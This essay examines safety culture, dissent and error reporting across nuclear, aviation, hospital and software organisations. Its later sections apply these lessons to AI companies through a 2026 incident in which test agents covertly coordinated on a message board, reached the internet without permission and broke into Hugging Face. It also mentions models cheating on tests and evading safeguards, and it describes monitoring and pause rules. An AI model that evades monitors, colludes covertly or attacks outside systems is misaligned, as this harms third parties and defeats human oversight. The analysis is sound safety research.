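Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rarely use its formal channels for dissent. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports about ten cases a year or fewer, among thousands of decisions. Informal discussion may settle nearly all disagreements, or staff may think a formal dispute isn't worth the trouble. One reason might be the wait, since a non-concurrence took 59 working days and the NRC often missed its target of 135 for a differing professional opinion.

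In March 2026 the NRC cut these targets to 11–15 and 11–21 working days. Staff assigned to a case now work on nothing else, and the NRC first checks whether it has already answered the same question. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days. A faster answer matters a lot to a dissenter, especially if the NRC would otherwise act before answering.

The NRC also now ranks each case by its importance for safety and spends more effort on the important ones. This is sensible when everyone agrees on how important an issue is, but the dissenter may be disputing that. At Davis-Besse, the deposits had seemed unimportant for years. Mike King, a senior NRC official, says the changes won't make reviews less thorough, but two cases are too few to tell whether he is right.

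### Where a just culture draws the line

A just culture needs some way to tell honest errors from reckless conduct. Reason's approach is to judge what people did and why, rather than how much damage followed. In practice, a manager looking into an unsafe act would ask roughly the following:

1. Did the person intend to cause harm?
2. Was the person under the influence of alcohol or drugs?
3. Did the person knowingly break a rule that was clear and possible to follow?
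4. Would a similar person, with the same training and in the same situation, probably have done the same?

The fourth question is called the *substitution test*. TWA 514 is a good example because another crew had made the same mistake on the same approach. Punishing either crew would not have fixed the misleading approach. The flights also show why damage is a poor guide to blame, since one crew died and the other landed safely after much the same error.

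A pilot who understands the minimum altitude and goes below it to save time is reckless, even if he lands safely, because he is knowingly taking a serious risk for no good reason.

Many cases fall between these two. A mechanic might skip a check because everyone on the shift skips it and the schedule leaves no time for it. He knows he is breaking the rule but probably doesn't think skipping the check is dangerous, and a replacement would soon skip it too. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture into American healthcare, recommends coaching people in such cases and removing whatever rewards the shortcut. Punishing the mechanic would mainly teach the rest of the shift to hide the checks they skip.

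Dekker argues that organisations worry too much about where acceptable conduct ends and not enough about who decides. A manager who set the impossible schedule has an interest in finding the mechanic reckless. The aviation reporting system reduces this problem by fixing most of the conditions for immunity in advance and keeping the reports away from the FAA, though somebody still has to decide whether a violation was inadvertent.

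### Are some accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that even excellent organisations would fail at some tasks. He developed his theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, explain that it depends on two features of a system:

- **Interactive complexity:** parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand.
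- **Tight coupling:** a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to correct it.

In a system with both, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before anyone can stop them. Perrow called the results *normal accidents* because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one makes the system more complex. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as a safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people shouldn't build such systems where an accident would be catastrophic.

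He also saw a conflict in how to run them, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise and so calls for strict central control, while complexity calls for people on the spot to use their own judgement. The carrier research offers a partial answer. Crews trained in the same strict procedures can follow the hierarchy most of the time and still let a junior sailor act alone in an emergency.

Dulac and colleagues think Perrow was too pessimistic, because engineers can make a system safer without adding safety devices, by removing the hazard, simplifying the design or loosening the coupling. But they think the high-reliability researchers were too optimistic, because those researchers studied systems that were already fairly simple and loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart so that there is time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its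 planes, and its crew understand the technology almost completely. The space shuttle, by contrast, had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers to fly with unresolved problems. If its managers had stopped for every doubt, as a carrier could, they would have grounded the programme.

Safety also competes with fewer other goals on a peacetime aircraft carrier, where the main purpose of an exercise is to launch and land aircraft safely. Frontier AI companies have deadlines for their launches, as NASA did for the International Space Station. Before the Columbia accident, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down to a construction deadline for the station.

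Perrow's theory is hard to test. If a complex system has no accident for 30 years, he can say that one is still coming, or that the system was less tightly coupled than it looked. The high-reliability researchers have a similar problem. Roberts once proposed counting an organisation as highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and didn't. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any hazardous organisation would qualify, since one can imagine a failure every second. They prefer to compare accident rates, by which carrier landings look relatively dangerous.

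### Sagan's nuclear close calls

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked to the US nuclear arsenal for evidence that could favour either theory. The arsenal seemed a good case for the optimists, because it had backup systems, strict discipline and no accidental nuclear explosion, but he found a series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

One incident took place during the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962. A guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring triggered the wrong alarm, which sent pilots to their nuclear-armed fighters believing that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them. The alarm was meant to make the bases safer, but it created a new danger, as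 Perrow would have expected.

Sagan found that people's narrow interests limited what they learned from such incidents, although high-reliability theory predicts that an organisation will study them closely. Secrecy kept reports of close calls from others who could have used them, and commanders had careers and reputations to protect. Blaming a low-ranking operator was convenient because it left the system and its designers above suspicion. Outsiders didn't know about many of the incidents until Sagan found them decades later, which is some evidence that the lessons hadn't spread widely.

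La Porte and Rochlin replied that they had never claimed good organisation could rule out accidents. They were describing how a few organisations achieved unusual results, with great effort and no guarantee that the results would last. The last safeguard at Volk Field was a man in a car. Defenders of the arsenal can point out that he stopped the planes, so the safeguard worked. But when an accident is very unlikely in any one year, a record of no accidents doesn't show whether the safeguards are good or the organisation has been lucky.

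### Learning only from the successes

Roberts acknowledges that most research in the field still starts by picking organisations that seem reliable, or ought to be. Suppose that 80 out of 100 hazardous organisations let junior staff stop work, but the rule makes no difference, and one in ten organisations has a disaster with or without it. A researcher who visits the 90 that avoided disaster will find the rule at 72 of them, or 80%, and may conclude that it explains their success. The researcher would have to visit the other ten to learn that eight of them had the rule too.

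The original studies also covered small parts of much larger organisations, and Roberts warns that these weren't necessarily representative. Diablo Canyon belonged to Pacific Gas and Electric, whose management of the electricity grid was another of the group's early examples of high reliability. In 2010 one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, California, killing eight people.

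## Does a better information culture make organisations safer?

Error counts can mislead when used to compare the safety of open and closed organisations, because they usually include only the errors that somebody noticed and recorded. Suppose the staff of an open hospital ward make 25 drug errors in a month and record 20 of them, while the staff of a ward with a feared manager make 40 and record 4. Judged by recorded errors, the second ward looks five times safer, although its staff made more errors.

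### Edmondson's eight hospital units

Edmondson encountered this problem in the 1990s, in the drug-error study where a nurse said that people who made mistakes got "put on trial". She expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer errors. According to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a detailed summary of her 1996 paper, trained investigators spent six months looking for errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting daily and collecting confidential written reports. They counted preventable errors that had harmed a patient or could have done so. Separately, Edmondson sent a survey about each unit and its manager to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied.

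Units that staff rated more highly had more errors. Ratings of the nurse manager's coaching, the manager's direction, the unit's performance and its working relationships each correlated with the error rate at between 0.74 and 0.76, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the units matched exactly. Sicker patients didn't explain the link, which became slightly stronger once Edmondson allowed for how ill patients were.

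She began to suspect that the better teams were simply more willing to report errors. A second researcher, who knew neither the error counts nor the survey results, observed and interviewed staff in each unit and ranked the eight units by how openly they discussed mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, although one unit clearly did not fit the pattern. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001) reports that nurse managers in the punitive units tended to wear business suits, while those in the more open units often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes.

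The correlation also depended on how the investigators found the errors. Ratings of the manager's coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors the investigators knew about only because someone had volunteered them, but only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. If good managers caused more mistakes, the two figures should be similar. This is probably the most persuasive part of the study, but with eight units, chance alone could produce a gap that large. The survey statement closest to the theory, about whether people hold mistakes against you, also had a fairly weak correlation with the error rate (0.44, not statistically significant).

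The error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient-days. Westrum called the study a striking confirmation of his typology, because information about errors flowed best where managers encouraged openness. But he doubted that one unit really caught ten times as many errors as another. He thought it more likely that staff fixed many errors without reporting them, and he described the numbers as suggestive rather than definitive.

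Edmondson's data support the claim that staff report more errors when they see their manager as open. They don't show that open units make fewer errors, because she could not separate the errors people made from the errors they detected. Open teams may also catch more errors. *Nurses' practice environments, error interception practices, and inpatient medication errors* (Flynn, Liang and Dickson, 2012) linked a more supportive working environment to better interception of errors before they reached patients.

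A senior hospital manager who ranks units by their error counts may praise the ones where staff are most afraid to report errors.

### Deaths in intensive care

Deaths are much harder to hide than drug errors. In 1986, William Knaus and colleagues compared deaths among 5,030 intensive-care patients at 13 American hospitals with the number they expected, given how ill the patients were. One hospital had 41 deaths when the researchers expected 69, and another had 58% more than expected. The researchers thought these differences had more to do with how well staff worked together than with how much specialised treatment they gave or whether the hospital taught students.

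The study covered only 13 hospitals, so many other differences between them could have produced the same pattern, and Westrum acknowledges that a follow-up study didn't support the finding. A larger study by Stephen Shortell, Knaus and colleagues (1994) covered 42 units and 17,440 patients. It combined culture, leadership, communication and the handling of conflict into one measure. Units that scored well had shorter patient stays and lost fewer nurses, but didn't have significantly lower death rates. Better access to technology was associated with fewer deaths.

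Westrum remarks that if culture makes a difference, researchers shouldn't find it so hard to detect. That may be too pessimistic, because survival in intensive care depends mostly on the patient's illness. Teamwork could save some lives without a clear effect showing up in 42 units. But anyone who claims that better communication greatly reduces deaths has to explain why that reduction didn't show up.

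### What the questionnaires ask

Most research on culture relies on asking staff how far they agree with a set of statements.

| Survey | A statement from it |
|---|---|
| DORA's culture measure | "Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news" |
| Edmondson's psychological safety scale | "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you" |
| NHS Staff Survey, on fear | "I feel safe to speak up about anything that concerns me in this organisation" |
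| NHS Staff Survey, on futility | "I am confident my organisation would address my concern" |

DORA built its six statements from Westrum's table. The other five cover whether people on the team actively seek information, share responsibilities, are rewarded for working across functions, treat failures mainly as chances to improve the system, and welcome new ideas. Edmondson's scale has seven statements, and agreeing with some of them lowers the team's score. Three of them cover whether members can bring up tough issues, whether it is safe to take a risk, and whether it is difficult to ask for help.

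England's National Health Service (NHS) does something more useful for present purposes, which is to ask about fear and futility separately. More than 760,000 people took part in autumn 2025, according to NHS Staff Survey's *National Results*. Health Business' *NHS Staff Survey results published* gives the main figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feel safe to speak up | 61.83% | 60.29% |
| Confident the organisation would address the concern | 49.51% | 47.59% |

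The gap between the two answers in 2025 was 12.7 percentage points, so at least one in eight staff felt safe to speak up but weren't confident that anything would come of it. A hospital that asked only whether staff felt safe to speak up would miss them. Patient Safety Learning says that answers to both questions have changed little in five years, apart from the small recent decline. They vary more between types of organisation than over time. About 46% of ambulance trust staff did not say they felt safe to speak up, compared with about 30% in community trusts.

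The survey doesn't establish whether patients are safer where staff feel safer. An ambulance crew and a community nurse do very different work, so we would learn little about culture by comparing their employers' accident records.

### Safety climate and injuries

The largest body of evidence comes from factories, building sites and similar workplaces, where researchers study *safety climate*, meaning how much priority staff currently think safety gets. Questionnaires can measure this more easily than the deeper habits of a safety culture. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies, give a reasonable idea of how closely safety climate is associated with injuries.

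Christian and colleagues (2009) found a correlation of about −0.39 between a group's shared safety climate and its accidents and injuries, where −1 would mean that a better climate perfectly predicted fewer of them. The correlation was only about −0.14 for an individual worker's view of the climate. This may be because a worker's opinion reflects temperament as well as the workplace, and averaging a group's answers removes much of the effect of temperament.

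Beus and colleagues (2010) found that safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, but injuries predicted later safety climate slightly better, at about −0.29. Workers who have just seen a colleague get hurt have good reason to tell a researcher that management doesn't care about safety. Some of the link is therefore probably due to accidents affecting culture.

A correlation of −0.24 is small but not trivial. If climate and injuries both followed a bell curve, about 58% of workplaces with a worse-than-average climate would have more injuries than average, compared with 42% of workplaces with a better one. This may overstate the effect of climate, because dangerous workplaces often remain so. A foundry with many injuries last year will probably have many next year, and its workers may rate its climate badly in between even if the climate didn't cause the injuries.

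Beus and colleagues also found that the link between safety climate and injuries was stronger when questionnaires included questions about matters other than climate, and weaker when researchers counted injuries over a longer period. The part of safety climate that most reliably predicted injuries was whether workers thought managers were committed to safety. This fits Westrum's idea that staff adjust their behaviour to what leaders care about.

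### Software teams

DORA surveys software teams, whose work is closer to that of an AI company. The *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* found that teams with generative cultures had 30% higher organisational performance, which covers customers, profits and market share. They also did substantially better at delivering software quickly and reliably, keeping services running and working as a team.

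Keeping a service running is the outcome closest to safety. DORA asks respondents how often their service is unavailable, slow or wrong, and how often users complain about its reliability. It also measures the share of changes that cause a failure needing immediate repair, which it counts as part of software delivery. This share was 5% in the best-performing group and 64% in the worst. An information culture that helped a team move from 64% towards 5% would be valuable, though a crashed website is usually a much smaller problem than an unsafe AI model.

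The main weakness is that the same person rates both the culture and the results. Someone who enjoys the job may rate everything highly, and someone about to quit may rate everything poorly. If mood accounted for 30% of the variation in each rating, the ratings would have a correlation of 0.3 even if culture had no effect. DORA's report says that a generative culture "drives" performance, but DORA's web page for the report (2023) says only that the two "correlate". The web page is right to be more cautious, particularly since DORA thinks that good practices and a good culture help to produce each other.

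DORA found that teams that shared knowledge more freely delivered software better and had more reliable services, but their organisations performed slightly worse. DORA doesn't give a clear reason. Answering colleagues' questions may take time away from customers, or the result may be noise, since testing dozens of relationships tends to produce a few odd results by chance.

DORA's more recent work focuses on teams that use AI to write code. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) concluded from nearly 5,000 survey responses that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the dysfunctions of struggling ones. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, adds that AI helps teams produce more, but often makes their software less stable if their foundations are weak. DORA published another report in June 2026, on the financial returns.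 According to the Japanese technology site @IT (2026), it concluded that long-term success depends on building the right organisation and culture. If so, culture may matter more as AI writes more of the code, though this evidence is still mostly about productivity.

### Internal reports and lawsuits

Lawsuits and fines don't depend on how staff feel about their employer, so using them as measures avoids the problem of people rating their own results. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports by employees at more than 1,000 American public companies. Companies with more reports later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and the amounts were smaller.

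An earlier version of the study, *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), gives the effect sizes. It compares companies one standard deviation apart in how actively they used their systems, roughly the difference between an average company and one that uses its system more actively than five in six companies.

| In companies with more active systems | Next year | Next three years |
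|---|---|---|
| Pending lawsuits | 3.9% fewer | 6.9% fewer |
| Total settlements | 8.9% lower | 20.4% lower |

Stubben and Welch found that companies with more hotline reports had fewer lawsuits, and found no sign that their employees complained to regulators more often. If the number of reports mainly reflected how much was going wrong, these companies should have had more lawsuits. This is good evidence against the common assumption that many hotline reports mean a company has serious problems.

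It is weaker evidence that the hotline prevented the lawsuits. The companies that used their systems most were also more profitable, and those with weak governance used theirs less. Well-run companies may both fix problems early and encourage people to report them. If so, adding a hotline to a badly run company might achieve very little. Workplace safety is also only one category of report, alongside others such as theft, harassment and accounting, so fewer lawsuits may not mean fewer accidents.

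### Changing the culture on purpose

The best way to separate the effect of culture from that of everything else good managers do is to change the culture in some places, leave it unchanged in others and compare the results. Few researchers have done this, and their findings conflict.

Raemer and colleagues (2016) ran a randomised trial with 71 practising anaesthetists. Each took part in a simulated operation in which a surgeon, a nurse and another anaesthetist all gave them reason to object. Half took a workshop on speaking up before the simulation, and half took it afterwards. The workshop made no significant difference to how readily people spoke up. If anything, speaking up should have been easier than usual, because the doctors were experienced and could not harm a real patient or annoy a real surgeon.

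Over 12 weeks, Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek (2014) twice gave a randomly chosen group of supervisors individual feedback on how they talked to workers about safety and productivity. The feedback was based on what workers remembered of their latest conversation with their supervisor. Workers' ratings of the safety climate and scores from separate safety audits both improved. Neither changed for supervisors who got no feedback. The audit scores are the stronger evidence because they didn't depend on workers' opinions, but the trial measured safe practice rather than accidents.

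The largest study with deaths as its outcome (Neily et al., 2010) followed a training programme in American veterans' hospitals that taught surgical teams to challenge one another over safety risks. Surgical deaths fell by 18% at the 74 hospitals that had taken part and by 7% at 34 that had not yet done so. The study was not randomised, and the trained hospitals had started with a slightly higher death rate, about 17 per 1,000 operations compared with 15, so they had more room to improve. The programme also introduced checklists and briefings before operations, so it's hard to know how much of the benefit came from people speaking up.

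The workshop for speakers failed and the feedback for supervisors worked, but this may be a coincidence. The two trials had different participants and measured different things. Still, anyone who can fund only one programme has slightly better grounds for choosing one for supervisors.

### Ordinary accidents and rare disasters

It seems fairly well established that people report more to managers they see as open, and that a high number of reports is a poor indicator of danger. A better safety climate probably does reduce ordinary injuries somewhat, although the published correlations also partly reflect reverse causation and good management in general. Nobody has properly tested the much stronger claim that a generative culture prevents catastrophes.

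The main obstacle to answering this question is that disasters are rare. Suppose a bad information culture doubles a company's yearly chance of a disaster, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. Researchers would have to follow each group for 5,000 company-years to expect ten disasters among companies with bad cultures and five among those with good ones. Even then, chance alone could easily produce a split of ten to five. No survey of a few dozen companies over a decade could detect this effect, although halving the risk of a disaster would be very valuable.

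Using ordinary injuries as a substitute doesn't solve the problem, because a rig can be good at preventing them and bad at preventing blowouts. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, executives from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. Crews avoid such injuries by wearing gloves and watching their step, but to avoid a blowout they have to interpret pressure tests correctly, and the crew had misread one that day.

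The remaining evidence is about separate steps between information culture and safety, such as the record of how the O-ring warning failed to reach senior officials before Challenger's launch. Better information flow would have given those officials a chance to act on the warning, but one case isn't enough to tell how often such a chance would prevent a disaster.

Researchers could also measure the flow of information directly, by planting harmless errors and counting how many come to light. An AI company could put 20 wrong version labels into practice test records, then count how many of the labels staff noticed, how many they reported, and how many of those reports reached the launch meeting. Edmondson's hospital data were hard to interpret because a higher count could reflect either more errors or more openness about them. Here the company would know the true number of errors, so a rise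 in reports could only mean that staff were catching or reporting more of them. Staff might resent the exercise if managers used it to grade individuals, and they would probably behave differently once they knew about it.

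## Do the lessons of other industries apply to AI companies?

Almost all the evidence so far comes from people who work with patients, aircraft, reactors or machinery. A company that trains AI models has newer hazards, and its staff and competitors behave differently, so advice based on that evidence may not suit it. It would be useful to check the advice against an incident in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff discovered the break-in about a week later.

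### The case for borrowing

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues made an early case that these lessons apply to AI in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats organisational failure as one of four main sources of catastrophe. Engineers understood rockets and reactors fairly well and worked under strict rules, yet the Challenger and Chernobyl disasters still happened. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI developers, who understand their product less well and have fewer rules, should expect accidents too. The paper recommends the habits of high-reliability organisations, along with internal auditors and a chief risk officer. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues, similarly draws on established risk management and calls for leaders to set an example and companies to have a "speak-up culture".

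Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, argue that AI isn't so new that safety has to be reinvented for it. AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy, and they think good scores distract people from everything around the model. They find the usual preconditions of disaster throughout the technology industry, including constant rush and a dislike of bad news. One of their parallels is Silicon Valley Bank, where risk staff ran a test showing that rising interest rates could hurt the bank badly. The bank then changed the assumptions in its risk model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after rates rose. An AI company could make the same mistake by rewriting a safety test that its model had failed.

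Like Westrum, Kroll and colleagues mostly choose their examples already knowing the outcomes. For instance, they blame rushed maintenance for the loss of the American submarine Scorpion in 1968, but nobody has established why it sank.

Kroll and colleagues are more careful in their advice than in their account of history. Following Silbey, they warn against treating culture as a component that a company can install, like an operating system. Appointing an official critic, for example, may do little. Experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when everyone knows the dissent is part of the procedure. Even a sincere critic needs information, independence, protection and some influence over the decision.

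They also point out that permission to object doesn't change the outcome by itself. It matters more whether the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a certain kind of concern as decisive. If the engineer's company has a rule that a mismatched version label stops the launch until someone reruns the test, she only has to show the label, rather than win the argument each time despite pressure to launch on time. But a company can only make such rules for problems it has thought of.

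### Manheim's obstacles

David Manheim, who researches AI policy, also wants AI companies to have a safety culture, because audits and rules turn into box-ticking without one. But he thinks several features of the industry make such a culture hard to build.

One obstacle to applying these lessons is that AI companies have few safety routines. An aircraft carrier's crew calls out engine settings before every landing, and the repetition keeps people careful. Manheim argues that most AI risks are rare or lie in the future, so staff have little to practise on. This argument was more convincing before 2026. In a lawsuit against five AI companies, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites reports that companies were investigating thousands of cases in which models had acted outside human control. The plaintiffs have a reason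 to cite a large number, but even a few dozen cases would give staff something to practise on. They could rehearse stopping a test run, for example, even though they can't rehearse a catastrophe.

Manheim adds that people pay more attention to dangers that could hurt them personally, whereas AI risks mostly fall on others. Hazardous industries have this problem too, and it seems worst among the people who make the final decision. A pilot who ignores a warning may die in the crash, but the managers who approved Challenger's launch weren't on board, and neither were Columbia's managers.

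He also thinks AI companies have inherited unhelpful norms. Academics rarely consider whether their own work is dangerous, and start-ups like to move fast. Airlines used training to change a bad norm of co-pilots deferring to captains, but that took many years, and regulators eventually made the training compulsory.

Manheim is too generous to airlines and nuclear operators in saying that, unlike profit-seeking AI companies, they stop everything for a safety problem. The owner of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant wanted to keep its reactor running until a convenient date. Kroll and colleagues describe how Boeing, under commercial pressure, argued that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX was safe because it worked on a military tanker. Boeing didn't tell pilots about important differences between the two aircraft. After two fatal crashes, regulators grounded the fleet for well over a year. So the older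 industries may be safer partly because someone outside can stop them, rather than because their managers care less about money.

His last obstacle is hiring, since companies don't look for people who care about safety culture. The example of aircraft carriers is encouraging, because their crews include many teenagers with a few months' training who learn careful habits on the job. Whether the people with power over launches care about safety culture probably matters more than whether new hires do.

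### Reliable before it matters

Some AI companies plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and to stop if that isn't working. Raymond Arnold, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2023 that such a plan depends on whether the company really can stop. In his view, an indefinite pause has to be a real option before every step, and everyone with power has to see being ready for one as part of the job.

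Arnold expects pausing work at signs of danger to be difficult for mundane reasons. The signs may be subtle. A manager with idle staff feels pressure to give them something to do, and staff who fear for their jobs will push to restart. Researchers who think the pause is silly can take what they know to a competitor. Arnold concludes that reliability has to be among a company's top three priorities, because in practice the seventh priority gets dropped. Becoming reliable also takes time. He cites a group of hospitals in Iowa that reported reducing serious safety events over about eight years, though he isn't sure he believes the figures.

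The carriers support his point about preparation, since one ran more risk after it lost training time. But carrier crews also get feedback from every landing, and becoming reliable at something nobody has done before is hard. One reader replied to Arnold that companies designing computer chips or self-driving cars are a better model, because they build something new in stages and the team that looks for faults is often larger than the team that designs the product. A self-driving car company might start in a few districts in good weather and widen those limits as evidence comes in. At a company run this way, finding the wrong label would count as a success for the engineer's team.

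### What is different for someone with a concern

Thiokol's engineers and Marshall's managers disagreed about the effect of the cold, but both knew that a leaking joint was a fault. Staff at AI companies may not agree on what counts as a fault. When a model cheats on a test, one person sees a warning sign and another sees a nuisance that makes the score unreliable. OpenAI calls this behaviour a common and long-standing problem that affects all current leading models. OpenAI is right, and this makes the behaviour an obvious candidate for the normalisation of deviance.

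Experts also disagree about the risk itself. The lawsuit quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Kroll and colleagues reject describing AI as an existential risk because they think it draws attention away from how real systems fail. Nuclear workers, by contrast, don't have to persuade their managers that meltdowns are possible. The engineer's colleague who worries about a model's long-term goals can't avoid the dispute over AI risk, but the engineer can by discussing only the label, which is wrong whatever anyone thinks about extinction.

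Many AI staff own shares in their employer. Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares, of which she will receive $1 million only if she stays. If her warning caused a week's delay and this lowered the share price by 1%, she would lose $30,000. If the company dismissed her, she would lose the $1 million. The threat of dismissal would therefore deter her far more than the possible fall in the share price. However, the $2 million she already owns would make it easier for her to leave, provided she can sell the shares.

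Rivalry gives managers a reason to press on, and they may sincerely see it as a safety reason if they think a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, quotes former OpenAI researcher Will DePue as saying that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

Rivalry also encourages secrecy between teams, and an engineer who can't open another team's logs won't find the wrong label. But the staff in the Reuters report complained of too much openness, because anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the details of many projects, which made it easy for outsiders to steal them. In October 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Restricting access is a sensible response to spying, but it also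 means that fewer people will stumble on mistakes. A company could reduce this problem by letting a few trusted reviewers see everything.

Companies also review what their researchers publish. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. He says this affected which projects people started, because nobody wants to spend months on work they can't release. If so, the review can prevent unflattering research from being done at all. A former OpenAI researcher also says in the article that claims about how good AI will be face "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

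The first of these people asked for anonymity because he feared professional retaliation. Transformer describes a small field in which safety researchers often have friends, former colleagues and partners at the leading companies, so a reputation for making trouble could follow someone from one job to the next.

### What makes speaking up easier

AI companies have some advantages too. Skilled researchers are in demand, so many could find another job more easily than a Thiokol engineer who specialised in booster seals. This doesn't help everyone, as the workers on H-1B visas showed.

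An executive who warns the public about catastrophe may also find it difficult to tell an employee that the subject cannot be discussed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. But someone who has already accepted a large risk may not be swayed by more evidence of it. Staff can cite a leader's public warnings when they ask to be heard, but those warnings do not guarantee that the leader will listen.

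Staff can also reach their leaders directly. Thiokol's engineers couldn't get their objections to Aldrich, whereas OpenAI employees took worries about security to top executives and the board, according to NDTV. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. According to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report in DT Next, two employees emailed executives months before the break-in to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time.

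The workers spoke anonymously, but the newspaper saw the messages. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them. If the report is right, the warning reached the top intact and nothing changed, which shows that a short reporting line is of little use when the leader has already decided.

### How the news travelled in July 2026

The models in the incident were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and intended them to work separately, without internet access, but some had turned a shared internal service into a message board.

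| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The news didn't reach the leaders who handled the July response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the service | They rebuilt it, and tests resumed on 7 July |
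| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials they found matched some stolen from Hugging Face | They told Hugging Face, and the public the next day |

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed and others that it failed to act on. The warnings it failed to act on are more relevant here. Employees had noticed the message board twice before the break-in. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that neither the message board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July.

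This looks a lot like structural secrecy. Security staff saw an intruder in a software service, a problem they know how to handle. A researcher who studies whether models follow instructions would probably have been more alarmed that separate agents were cooperating against the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into either team's categories. The response on 5 July was a local fix in Westrum's sense, because it repaired the service without stopping the behaviour. Rebuilding the service erased the message board, but the agents had a new one the day after tests resumed.

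The May observation may have seemed less important at the time than it does in hindsight. It isn't clear how many other odd things the team saw that month, or whether leaders would have kept the tests off if they had known. OpenAI concedes only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Most of this account also comes from OpenAI. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events from 7 to 13 July, which left out the decisions in May and June.

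Nor was OpenAI alone. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked other systems.

### What OpenAI changed

The most important change is that staff need a reason to let an activity continue after an alert. Monitors now notify security and research staff about worrying behaviour, ideally within 30 minutes, and page them at any hour in the most serious cases. If the teams can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody thought it had to stop. The new rule resembles the practice on aircraft carriers, where flying stops before anyone has proved that there is a danger. It is also the sort of advance agreement that Kroll and colleagues recommend.

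OpenAI is also defining which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must be involved, and who may pause work, notify outsiders or approve a restart. These rules address the failures of May and June fairly directly. They would have done less for the two employees who emailed executives, because they were complaining about missing monitors rather than responding to an alert.

There is some evidence that researchers' warnings now have more influence. In September, OpenAI disclosed that a new model had got past its improved safeguards and reached the internet. It paused training of its most advanced models, and later said that it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns its researchers had raised. By then, however, state prosecutors were investigating and some OpenAI staff were urging a slowdown. Executives may have become more willing to listen to researchers,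 or they may have acted because ignoring them had become riskier.

### When AI agents do the work

In July, the first sign of a problem appeared in the agents' written reasoning, where one wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". Much of the discussion about speaking up assumes instead that a person sees the problem. OpenAI had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had mostly used it on internal coding work rather than research tests.

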